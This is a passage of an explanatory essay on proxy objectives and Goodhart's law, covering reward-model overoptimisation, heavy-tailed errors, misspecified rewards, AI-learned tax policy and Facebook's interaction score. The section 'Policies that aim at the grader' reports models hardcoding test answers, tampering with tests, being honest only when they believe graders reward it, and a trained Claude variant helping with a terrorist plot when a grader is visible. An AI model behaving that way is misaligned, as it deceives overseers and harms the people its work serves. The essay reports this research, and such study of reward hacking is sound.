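Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version. If the value and the error have equal variances, half of any gain in expected score is real. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 100 options has an average score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. The best of 1,000 has an average score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the value, only a tenth of the gain is real.

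This kind of error is disappointing but not dangerous, because true value never falls as the score rises. A city that picks the top-scoring plan out of 1,000 gets half the value its score indicated, but still more than if it had picked from 100.

### When extreme errors are too common

That reassurance depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. Normal distributions are light-tailed, and they almost never produce a value ten standard deviations above the average.

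*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens when the error has a much heavier tail than the true value. Suppose the true value $W$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a selector keeps only options scoring above a threshold. The table gives the average $W$ of the options it keeps, first when the error has the same normal distribution as $W$, and then when the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for every $x \geq 1$.

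| Keep options scoring above | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a stricter threshold makes the selection worse. An option could score 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, but a true value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million options, whereas an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand. So nearly every option that scores above 10 is an ordinary one with a huge error. Kwa and colleagues proved that, as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options approaches the average of all options. They also proved that if the error's tail is light enough and $W$ has no upper limit, the true value of the selected options rises without limit.

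Both theorems assume that value and error are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. A related result, which doesn't need that assumption, concerns the penalty that developers of language models often apply when a policy moves away from a reference policy. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average scores and almost no divergence from the reference policy.

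To see how, suppose a policy behaves exactly like the reference policy except that, with a small probability $\alpha$, it produces an outcome scoring above $t$. If outcomes like that originally had probability $q$, the distance is roughly

$$\alpha \log \frac{\alpha}{q}$$

Setting $\alpha = 10/t$ raises the average score by about 10 points. If $q = 1/t^3$, the distance is about 0.15 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0003 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the same gain requires a smaller distance as the outcomes get more extreme. In the second case, the policy is good 99.999 per cent of the time and otherwise does something absurd that scores a million, but the penalty would hardly affect it. With a light tail such as $q = e^{-t}$, the distance stays at about 10.

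Training won't necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people prefer, and mostly didn't find them. Starling 7B's scores looked roughly normally distributed for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, but were ambiguous for random text. A smaller reward model's scores for random text also looked roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues then searched deliberately for nonsense that scored highly. A policy that produced the best result of that search one per cent of the time would have been at a distance of more than 13, and its average reward would have risen by only about 0.02. So heavy tails are probably not the main problem with reward models like these, but they may be a problem for rewards taken from the outside world, where heavy-tailed quantities are common.

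### The worst component sets the tail

Kwa and colleagues analyse a score with a single error term. A composite has an error in every component, so extending their result to composites is an inference. If the components' errors are independent, their weighted sum has a tail at least as heavy as the heaviest among them, because one enormous error makes the whole sum enormous unless the others cancel it, which light-tailed errors almost never do.

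If nine of ten equally weighted components have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth has the error from the table, the sum of the nine normal errors has a standard deviation of 3 and almost no chance of exceeding 50. The tenth error exceeds 50 once in 125,000 times. Cutting that component's weight to a tenth of its original value makes errors of that size a thousand times rarer, but its errors still account for nearly all the extreme scores beyond some point.

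Campbell assumed that several imperfect indicators are safer together than alone. That assumption therefore holds for ordinary noise, which averages out, but fails for rare, enormous errors. In a welfare index, such errors are more likely to come from a component without a natural ceiling, such as reported income or money saved, than from a satisfaction rating from 1 to 10, which can be wrong by at most 9 points. If two components share a flaw, for instance because both come from the same survey, their errors are not independent and can reinforce each other.

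### Nine faulty rewards

In the selection model with independent errors, the worst outcome is no improvement, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender ended up below its starting point because it raised its proxy by reducing things people wanted. In the main controlled test of how often that happens to trained policies, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, trained policies on each proxy and scored them on a separate true reward.

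One environment simulates highway traffic in which a policy drives a few of the cars and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short journeys and gentle acceleration. A second simulates an epidemic, using population data from Austin, Texas. Each day the policy sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and can tighten, loosen or maintain social distancing rules, which have five stages. The true reward balances public health, the economy and political cost. In a third, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. It chooses a dose every five minutes based on four hours of noisy glucose readings. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river.

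Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies by type of error. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an "ontological" error measures a different concept, such as average speed instead of journey time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

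The experiments varied the strength of the optimisation mainly by changing the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
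| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for illness | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost ignored | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
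| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Optimising five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward as networks grew. In four of those five cases, the fall was sudden. Past a certain size, the policy switched to a different strategy, and the proxy rose sharply while the true reward dropped. The true reward fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights and three of the four with wrong concepts. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, and Pan and colleagues chose proxies they knew were faulty, but the pattern fits the argument that omitting a quantity is more dangerous than underweighting it.

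The clearest example is a car trying to join a highway from an on-ramp, where the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic already on the highway. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp permanently. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and merging would leave all 20 cars travelling at 27. If the car stays on the ramp, the average is $19 \times 30 / 20 = 28.5$, which is a higher score than merging gives, even though the driver on the ramp never reaches their destination.

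The small network apparently never learned this trick, so testing it would not have revealed the problem. Anyone who saw sensible merging in small networks and then trained a larger one on the same reward would have been surprised, and extrapolating from the earlier results would not have helped.

The epidemic result is harder to call a failure. The proxy included health and the economy but not political cost. The larger policies imposed restrictions early, before hospitals filled up, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. That looks like a success by the standards of most governments during the pandemic, and it counts as a loss only because the true reward includes the political cost of imposing restrictions when the public can see little sign of illness. Designers who think governments should act early despite that political cost would prefer the proxy.

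The insulin case also depends on whose welfare counts. The proxy was a medical measure of risk, and larger policies reduced it by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues considered a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, with insulin at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the extra insulin the larger policies gave cost more than the reduction in risk was worth. A richer patient might gladly pay for it. A health service would have to decide which patient's preferences its reward should represent, and that decision matters more with a larger network.

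Changes other than network size also lowered the true reward. In traffic, letting the policy control acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic, wider testing gave the policy better information and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm under the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. But when Pan and colleagues trained one policy on that proxy for longer, the true reward rose with the proxy reward for a while and then fell, so this "no" entry in the table depends on when training stops.

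These failures occurred even though most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran policies 30 times and correlated the two rewards across runs. The correlation was usually positive and often strong, both early in training and when the proxy was highest, though it was lower by then. It was negative for average speed on the on-ramp. A positive correlation shows that the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together across the situations one policy encounters, but not what will happen when training moves to a different policy, such as one that closes the on-ramp. A designer who validates a welfare index by showing that it correlates with surveys of well-being likewise hasn't shown that the two will still agree under a different policy.

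### The shape of the decline

Pan and colleagues could compute their true rewards from formulas. Human ratings are expensive, and measuring a whole curve would take an enormous number of them. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

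The experiments used two optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Best-of-$n$ sampling, the simplest form of selection, leaves the model unchanged, generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. This is over-optimisation, which means optimising past the point at which further gains in the proxy reduce intended welfare.

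Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Here $\alpha$ describes how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement-learning formula it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at the start about 2.7 times as far out. Beyond those points the user would have been better off with the untrained model.

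Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. This increased the distance $d$ only from about 2.4 to 3.2, because $d$ grows with the logarithm of $n$. Still, they made the prediction in advance, which is rare in this field.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores held up longer. More training data generally helped too, but neither change removed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size was little better than chance.

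Under the selection formula, true value always rises with the score, so independent normal noise cannot fully explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to optimisation producing answers for which the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, longer answers may tend to be better among the ordinary answers in the training data. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in that data, and the reward model still scores them higher for their length after the extra length has stopped helping.

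Their results seem to conflict with Pan and colleagues' on one point, because larger networks did not exploit the proxy more. A policy with 6 billion parameters had a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. One possible reason is that small networks failed to find the strategy of stopping a car on a ramp, whereas any language model can write a longer answer. But the evidence is limited, since only two policy sizes were compared.

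The gold model is also a proxy for what people want. The curves show only the loss from imitating the gold model badly, and leave out any error in the gold model itself. Over-optimisation could therefore start earlier when the results are judged by people rather than by the gold model.

Changing a model's instructions can raise its score without improving its work, even when no training takes place. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic process revised the instructions given to a language model that looked for defects. One revision raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, because the model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. Its precision in identifying defects did not change.

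### Policies that aim at the grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. Wang and colleagues describe how proxy exploitation has progressed since then. Policies begin by padding answers with whatever tends to score well, and more capable ones fabricate reasoning, exploit the biases of a particular judge, or tamper with the tests. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on the test data, or play down problems in order to score well.

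Such behaviour might be a collection of separate bad habits, or it might come from a more general tendency to learn what the grader rewards and do that. The distinction matters for composite objectives because a policy with separate habits exploits only the flaws it has already found, while a policy that learns how its score is calculated could exploit a flaw in a new index the first time it meets one.

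Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to measure the general tendency. Simply telling a model what its grader likes is unreliable, because the model may not believe it. Instead they trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbook pages written as if certain facts were true. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain style of code while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

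$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader wants the style} - \text{rate when the grader wants the opposite}$$

where each rate is the percentage of answers in that style. If one copy uses the style 90 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, the gap is 70 points. Because somebody else always wants the opposite of what the grader wants, a model that was merely trying to please its users would produce a negative gap. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as this causal effect of beliefs about the grader on behaviour, so it makes no claim about what the model ultimately wants.

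They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The gap tended to grow from early to late versions. When neither of the competing authorities was a grader, as with users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. The later versions had therefore become more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than more obedient in general.

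Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the job without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finished work. This belief affected the early version much less. Such a model could score highly on a composite objective that includes honesty for as long as it believed somebody was checking.

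To check the method, they used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average gap rose from 33 points for the ordinary model to 86 for the cheating one. The gap changed much less for another cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating behaviour less thoroughly.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have been too mild or too different from o3's to produce the effect. With one positive result from a commercial training run and one negative result from an open one, it is too early to say how general the trend is.

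A model can also seek reward only in situations that look like tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them broken or impossible to solve honestly. The resulting model cheated at graded tasks. It refused, as the normal version did, when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but it would help with the plot if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible.

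Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly, if the trait is correlated with something that is rewarded. Evolutionary biologists describe this process with the Price equation, in which a trait's average level changes in proportion to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, the equivalent of reproductive success is how much more likely an answer becomes. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are flattering, and these happen to be slightly more accurate, so that each round of training that rewards only accuracy multiplies their probability by 1.1 relative to the others. The flattering share rises to 42 per cent after one round and to about 99 per cent after 50 rounds of the same pressure.

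*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this account in simulations and on small language models. In the simulations, the reward depended only on a hidden quality, and the researchers varied how common an unrewarded trait was initially and how strongly it was correlated with that quality. The equation closely matched the trait's rise. If no answer showed the trait at the start, it could not spread, even if answers with it would have earned high rewards.

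On 3 December 2026, researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations of misbehaviour that they have so far mostly argued about in words. The designer of a composite objective could use such measurements to find which component is making an unwanted habit more common.

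One hypothesis is that varied training, which developers generally want, favours reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards can raise reward in every environment, whereas a shortcut that works in one environment earns no reward in the next. In a toy model described in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if training was diverse enough. The diversity needed followed a power law, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability of reward-seeking required diversity to grow by a constant factor. No published experiment on a full-sized model has yet confirmed this relationship.

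### Errors that do no harm, or help

Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as networks grew. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's ordinary score, which players normally raise by shooting. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards went up. (Some policies instead found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.)

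Wahi gives the simplest case of a harmless error, a score that is too high by the same amount for every option. Such a score still ranks the options correctly, so choosing the best of any number of them loses nothing. The harm from an error depends on whether it favours the options that optimisation can reach. As optimisation strengthens, true value may therefore rise and then fall, but it may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or dip and recover.

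Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on training. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the logit of an output $y$, a number that determines how likely the policy is to produce it, at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. An output that scores below average generally loses probability, so it rarely matters whether its low score is exactly right. An output that the policy almost never produces has little influence either, even if its score is badly wrong.

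This second kind of harmless error is compatible with the results on heavy tails, in which rare outputs with extreme scores cause the harm, because the two analyses make different assumptions. Shang and colleagues limit every reward to between −1 and 1, so no single score can be enormous. Their guarantee also requires mis-scored outputs to be exponentially rarer for longer training runs. Ignoring rare errors is therefore reasonable when scores are bounded and training is short.

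Some errors even speed up learning. Suppose the best output is worth 1 but has a probability of only 0.001, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 0.1, and everything else is worth −1. The average reward is about −0.82. By the formula, the mediocre output's logit grows at a rate of 0.16 and the best output's at 0.0018, about 90 times more slowly. The policy settles on the mediocre output, which brings its average reward close to 0.8. The best output is then only slightly better than average, so its probability grows very slowly. If the designer wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the best output is the only one with an above-average reward, and the policy learns to produce it without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long. Their proof assumes a simplified policy with a single input and exact knowledge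 of the average effect of each update.

A reward model's accuracy therefore only partly predicts how well a policy trained on it will do. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models and compared the results with how often each reward model ranked answers correctly. A version of this accuracy that did not count harmless mistakes usually predicted the results better than the standard version. But its correlation with the trained models' improvement was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative.

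Composites that give partial credit can have the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with two formal requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward summed two equally weighted components, giving half a point for each requirement met. The other gave a point only if the response met both. When the untrained model already met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one from the summed reward, but could learn both from the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met the two requirements about equally often, either reward tended to work.

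The starting probabilities do not fully determine what the model learns. In some cases with one easy and one hard requirement, the model learned both quickly from partial credit but failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. The medical checklist with a single all-or-nothing group had a similar difficulty. A designer could sample a few hundred answers from the untrained policy to estimate how often it meets each criterion and how often it meets all of them. If it never meets them all, the all-or-nothing reward has nothing to reinforce, so partial credit is the better starting point.

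## When the people affected adapt to the policy

A designer can sample an untrained policy's answers before training begins, but it is harder to find out how people will behave under a new policy, because they have had no reason to respond to it yet. Suppose a city finds that a clinic's recorded visits are a good guide to how ill its patients are, and trains a policy that funds clinics by recorded visits. Clinics then start splitting one long visit into two short ones, and recorded visits stop being a good guide to illness, as Goodhart's law predicts.

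Write $\tau$ for a policy, $b_0$ for how people behaved before it and $b(\tau)$ for how they behave once they have adapted to it. Past data describe the score $S(\tau, b_0)$, but the city will get $S(\tau, b(\tau))$. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection to the forecasting of economic policy in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. To meet it, a designer has to solve

$$\max_\tau \; S(\tau, b(\tau))$$

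This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy after considering how the followers will respond in their own interest. A leader who predicts those responses correctly can still choose a bad policy, because the responses can also make the score a worse measure of intended welfare, as the clinics' response did.

### Taxing a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tried to learn the policy and people's responses to it together. Their simulated economy, called Gather-Trade-Build, has four or ten workers who move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the revenue goes back to the workers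 in equal shares. The planner can see prices and what each worker owns, but not their skill levels.

Workers and planner both learn by reinforcement learning. A worker's reward is the change in utility, which grows with coins $C$ at a diminishing rate and falls with accumulated labour $L$:

$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L, \qquad \eta = 0.23$$

The planner's reward is the change in a social welfare score. Training the planner and the workers at the same time is unstable because every tax change alters which actions benefit the workers, and workers who are still learning give the planner misleading evidence about the tax. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained in stages. The workers first learned in an economy without taxes, where the penalty for working rose gradually so that they wouldn't settle on doing nothing. They then faced largely random tax rates and learned to respond to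 many different schedules. The planner started to optimise in earnest only after that, while the workers kept adapting.

For one of its two objectives, the planner maximised equality times productivity:

$$\left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right) \times \sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

With $N$ workers, the multiplier $N/(N-1)$ makes the first factor exactly 0 when one worker holds all the coins. The other objective, which Zheng and colleagues call utilitarian, averages the workers' utilities with weights inversely proportional to their coins, so it favours poor workers more than a plain sum would.

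The main baseline was the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for the best tax rates in an economy where everyone makes a single decision. In a simulation of that kind with 100 workers, the learned rates closely matched the formula's. In Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, the learned policy beat the Saez formula by over 12 per cent on equality times productivity and by over 8 per cent on the utilitarian objective. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent. The learned policy also beat both a policy of no taxes and a version of the 2018 US federal tax schedule.

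### Earning in bursts

In the four-worker economy, the learned schedule had its highest marginal tax rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins a year, and its lowest on incomes from 9 to 39 coins and from 160 to 510. The most skilled worker transferred 46 per cent more wealth to the others than under the rival schedules. Workers also adjusted their earnings. Yearly incomes above 510 coins, where the top bracket began, became 92 per cent less common, and incomes between 204 and 510 became at least 64 per cent more common.

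High earners found a way to pay less. They shifted work, and with it income, from one tax year to another, so that more of their coins fell into brackets with low rates. Two simplified schedules show why this can pay. Suppose a builder earns 320 coins over two years:

| Rates on income up to 40, from 40 to 160, and above 160 | Total tax on 160 coins each year | Total tax on 320 coins in one year, none in the other |
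|---|---|---|
| 10%, 60%, 10% | 152 | 92 |
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 56 | 76 |

Under the schedule with a hump in the middle, the builder saves 60 coins by earning everything in one year, because the heavily taxed range then applies once instead of twice. Under the rising schedule, doing this costs the builder 20 coins. If marginal rates never fall as income grows, moving a coin from a lean year to a rich one can never lower the tax on it. This explains why Zheng and colleagues didn't see people shifting income this way under the US schedule, whose rates rise throughout.

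Annual income is a fair guide to who is well off as long as people earn steadily. Under the learned tax schedule, a rich builder could look poor every other year by shifting income between years. This did not distort the planner's score, which counted accumulated coins, but it did reduce the tax the planner could collect from the people it was most meant to tax. The learned policy still outperformed the alternatives because it had been trained against workers who shifted their income this way.

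### The elasticity that worked best

The Saez formula sets the marginal rate at income $z$ to

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e}$$

Here $G(z)$ is the weight society puts on people earning more than $z$, and $a(z)$ describes how incomes are distributed around and above that point. The elasticity $e$ measures how strongly income responds to the share of it that people keep. If that share rises by 10 per cent, income rises by about 9 per cent when the elasticity is 0.87 and by about 33 per cent when it is 3. With $G = 0.2$ and $a = 2$, the formula gives a rate of 31 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second.

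Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity in a standard way, by running the four-worker economy under a range of flat taxes, recording total income and fitting a line. This gave 0.87. They then tried many values in the formula and let the workers adapt to the resulting taxes. Welfare was highest with an elasticity of about 3.

The paper attributes much of the gap to trade between workers. When the tax rate on incomes from 204 to 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices and sales fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income, although neither earned enough to pay that rate. The Saez formula misses this loss because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. A higher elasticity lowers the tax rates the formula produces, which happens to offset the omission. The value of 3 is therefore better understood as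 a correction than as a more accurate estimate of how sensitive workers are to tax.

This also affects how to read the gains of 8 and 12 per cent. Zheng and colleagues gave the Saez formula its best-performing elasticity, which they could find only by simulating the whole economy repeatedly. A real government would have had only the estimate of 0.87, and would have done worse using it.

### What the product leaves out

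Multiplying equality by productivity sounds like a compromise between the two, but the formula simplifies to something more specific. Rank four workers from poorest to richest, with coins $C_1 \le C_2 \le C_3 \le C_4$. The product then equals

$$2C_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}C_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}C_3 + 0 \cdot C_4$$

The richest worker's coins do not affect the score. If the four workers hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, productivity is 100, equality is two thirds and the score is 66.7. If the richest worker's holding rises to 100 coins, productivity rises to 160, equality falls to 0.417 and the score is still 66.7. This holds for any number of workers. The richest worker's efforts raise the planner's score only if some of the proceeds reach the others through taxes or trade. Some people would endorse that rule, but few would guess that "equality times productivity" implies it.

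The product also leaves out effort. Suppose a worker with 1,000 coins could earn 10 more by building another house. By the utility formula, the extra coins are worth about 2.0 points to this worker, but building costs 2.1 points of labour, before counting any gathering, so the worker would rather rest. Unless this worker is the richest, building the house would still raise the product, because it has no term for labour or free time. The utilitarian objective does subtract labour.

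With four workers, the two objectives led to similar tax schedules, so the omission made little difference. With ten, the schedules differed, and overall tax rates were lower under the product. One would expect lower rates from an objective that rewards extra work without counting the burden on the worker, though Zheng and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

### Trusting a policy outside its simulator

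Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy. Their simulated economy omits many of the choices, costs and differences between people that matter in a real one, and its workers are rational. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls its work a proof of concept and declines to endorse the learned policies for real policymaking.

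The workers can respond to a tax only by moving, gathering, trading, building or stopping work. The simulator has no actions for hiding income, hiring an accountant or leaving the country. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the result suggestive rather than decisive for this reason, and because the ranking of tax policies depends on the welfare objective. Later research has begun to add some of the missing responses. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) models several competing governments, each with its own households. Economists have long studied this kind of competition, in which a tax base can move elsewhere.

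The learned schedules also seem to fit details of the simulator. On maps divided in two by water, the best rates depended on which workers started on the side with more resources. Zheng and colleagues could not explain these schedules intuitively and took the differences as evidence that the method adapts. A finance ministry might reasonably worry about a tax schedule that changes with the map. The shape of the schedule also changed between versions of the research. In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the learned policy had a higher top rate than the policies it was compared with and beat the Saez formula by 16 per cent.

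That earlier version included a test with people, who played for money on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The learned taxes achieved a balance of equality and productivity similar to the Saez formula's, and higher welfare on the measure that favours the poor. It is encouraging that a policy trained on simulated workers worked at all with human ones, but it lost the clear lead it had in simulation on the objective it was trained for.

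Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, questioned how much the planner was adapting. They replaced all its observations with a fixed string of ones, and its performance in Gather-Trade-Build did not change. Constant tax rates would apparently have done as well, so the planner's advantage came from the rates it found in training rather than from reacting to events. In three other simulated environments, they compared the AI Economist with an epsilon-greedy bandit, a simple algorithm that mostly repeats the best policy so far and occasionally tries another. The bandit matched or beat the AI Economist in two of them. Language models that proposed each new policy after reading a record of past policies and results found good ones in far fewer trials.

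Larger simulations have not settled the matter. Rawat describes TaxAI, a simulation of up to 10,000 households calibrated to US data, in which households again learned to avoid tax. In a later study that used TaxAI with 1,000 households, the learned policy produced four times the output per head of the Saez formula and a nineteenfold improvement on the 2022 US schedule. A new tax schedule is very unlikely to multiply a real country's output by anything like that, so these figures probably reflect the simulator more than the effects of taxation.

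### Taxpayers who vote

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained workers with language models. It simulated up to 100 workers, each a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a written persona such as a start-up founder who resents high taxes. The workers' skills followed the distribution of incomes in US census data. Another copy of the model acted as planner and proposed changes to the tax rates based on the results of earlier changes.

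The planner did badly when it changed taxes too often. It reached 62 per cent of the best achievable welfare with a tax year of 8 steps, and 90 per cent with a tax year of 128 steps. Workers needed about 120 steps to finish adjusting their hours to a new schedule, so a planner that changed taxes sooner was judging each schedule by how people behaved while they were still adjusting. Evaluating a real policy after a few months risks the same mistake.

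With seven tax brackets, the planner's final schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the US schedule, and a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez schedule did better in both of the paper's main comparisons, although Karten and colleagues report improvements on Saez in their abstract. They found the Saez schedules by starting from the planner's solution and improving it, so the comparisons are somewhat unfair to the planner.

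In another experiment, workers voted each year on who should set the taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, though no one had programmed them to. Their utility stayed at around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 per cent lower. Karten and colleagues call this majority exploitation. With 100 workers, the elected planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped under a good tax schedule and drifted under a poor one.

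Three copies of one small model are weak evidence about voters, but the experiment illustrates a response that the earlier simulations did not allow, in which people change who controls the policy instead of how much they work. Even a well-designed objective can be useless if the people who benefit from a worse one can vote it out.

### Facebook's score for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to improve users' well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported another motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based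 on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

The new ranking aimed to raise a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which was a weighted sum:

| Action on a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or confirmed attendance at an event | 30 |

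Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a post with 1,000 likes and nothing else scored 1,000, and a post with 100 likes and 50 long comments scored 1,600, whether the comments were affectionate or furious. An angry face and a heart each counted as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook gave reactions this weight because they signalled a stronger emotional response.

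In an internal note quoted in a CNN report on KEYT's website, Facebook staff asked how to set the weights scientifically in little over a month. They surveyed tens of thousands of users and studied the company's data, then relied partly on trial and error and on judgement. A spokeswoman said that Facebook had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested several versions before launch. But the surveys and past data covered only the posts that people were already writing, so Facebook could not use them to see what publishers would write once comments were worth 30 points.

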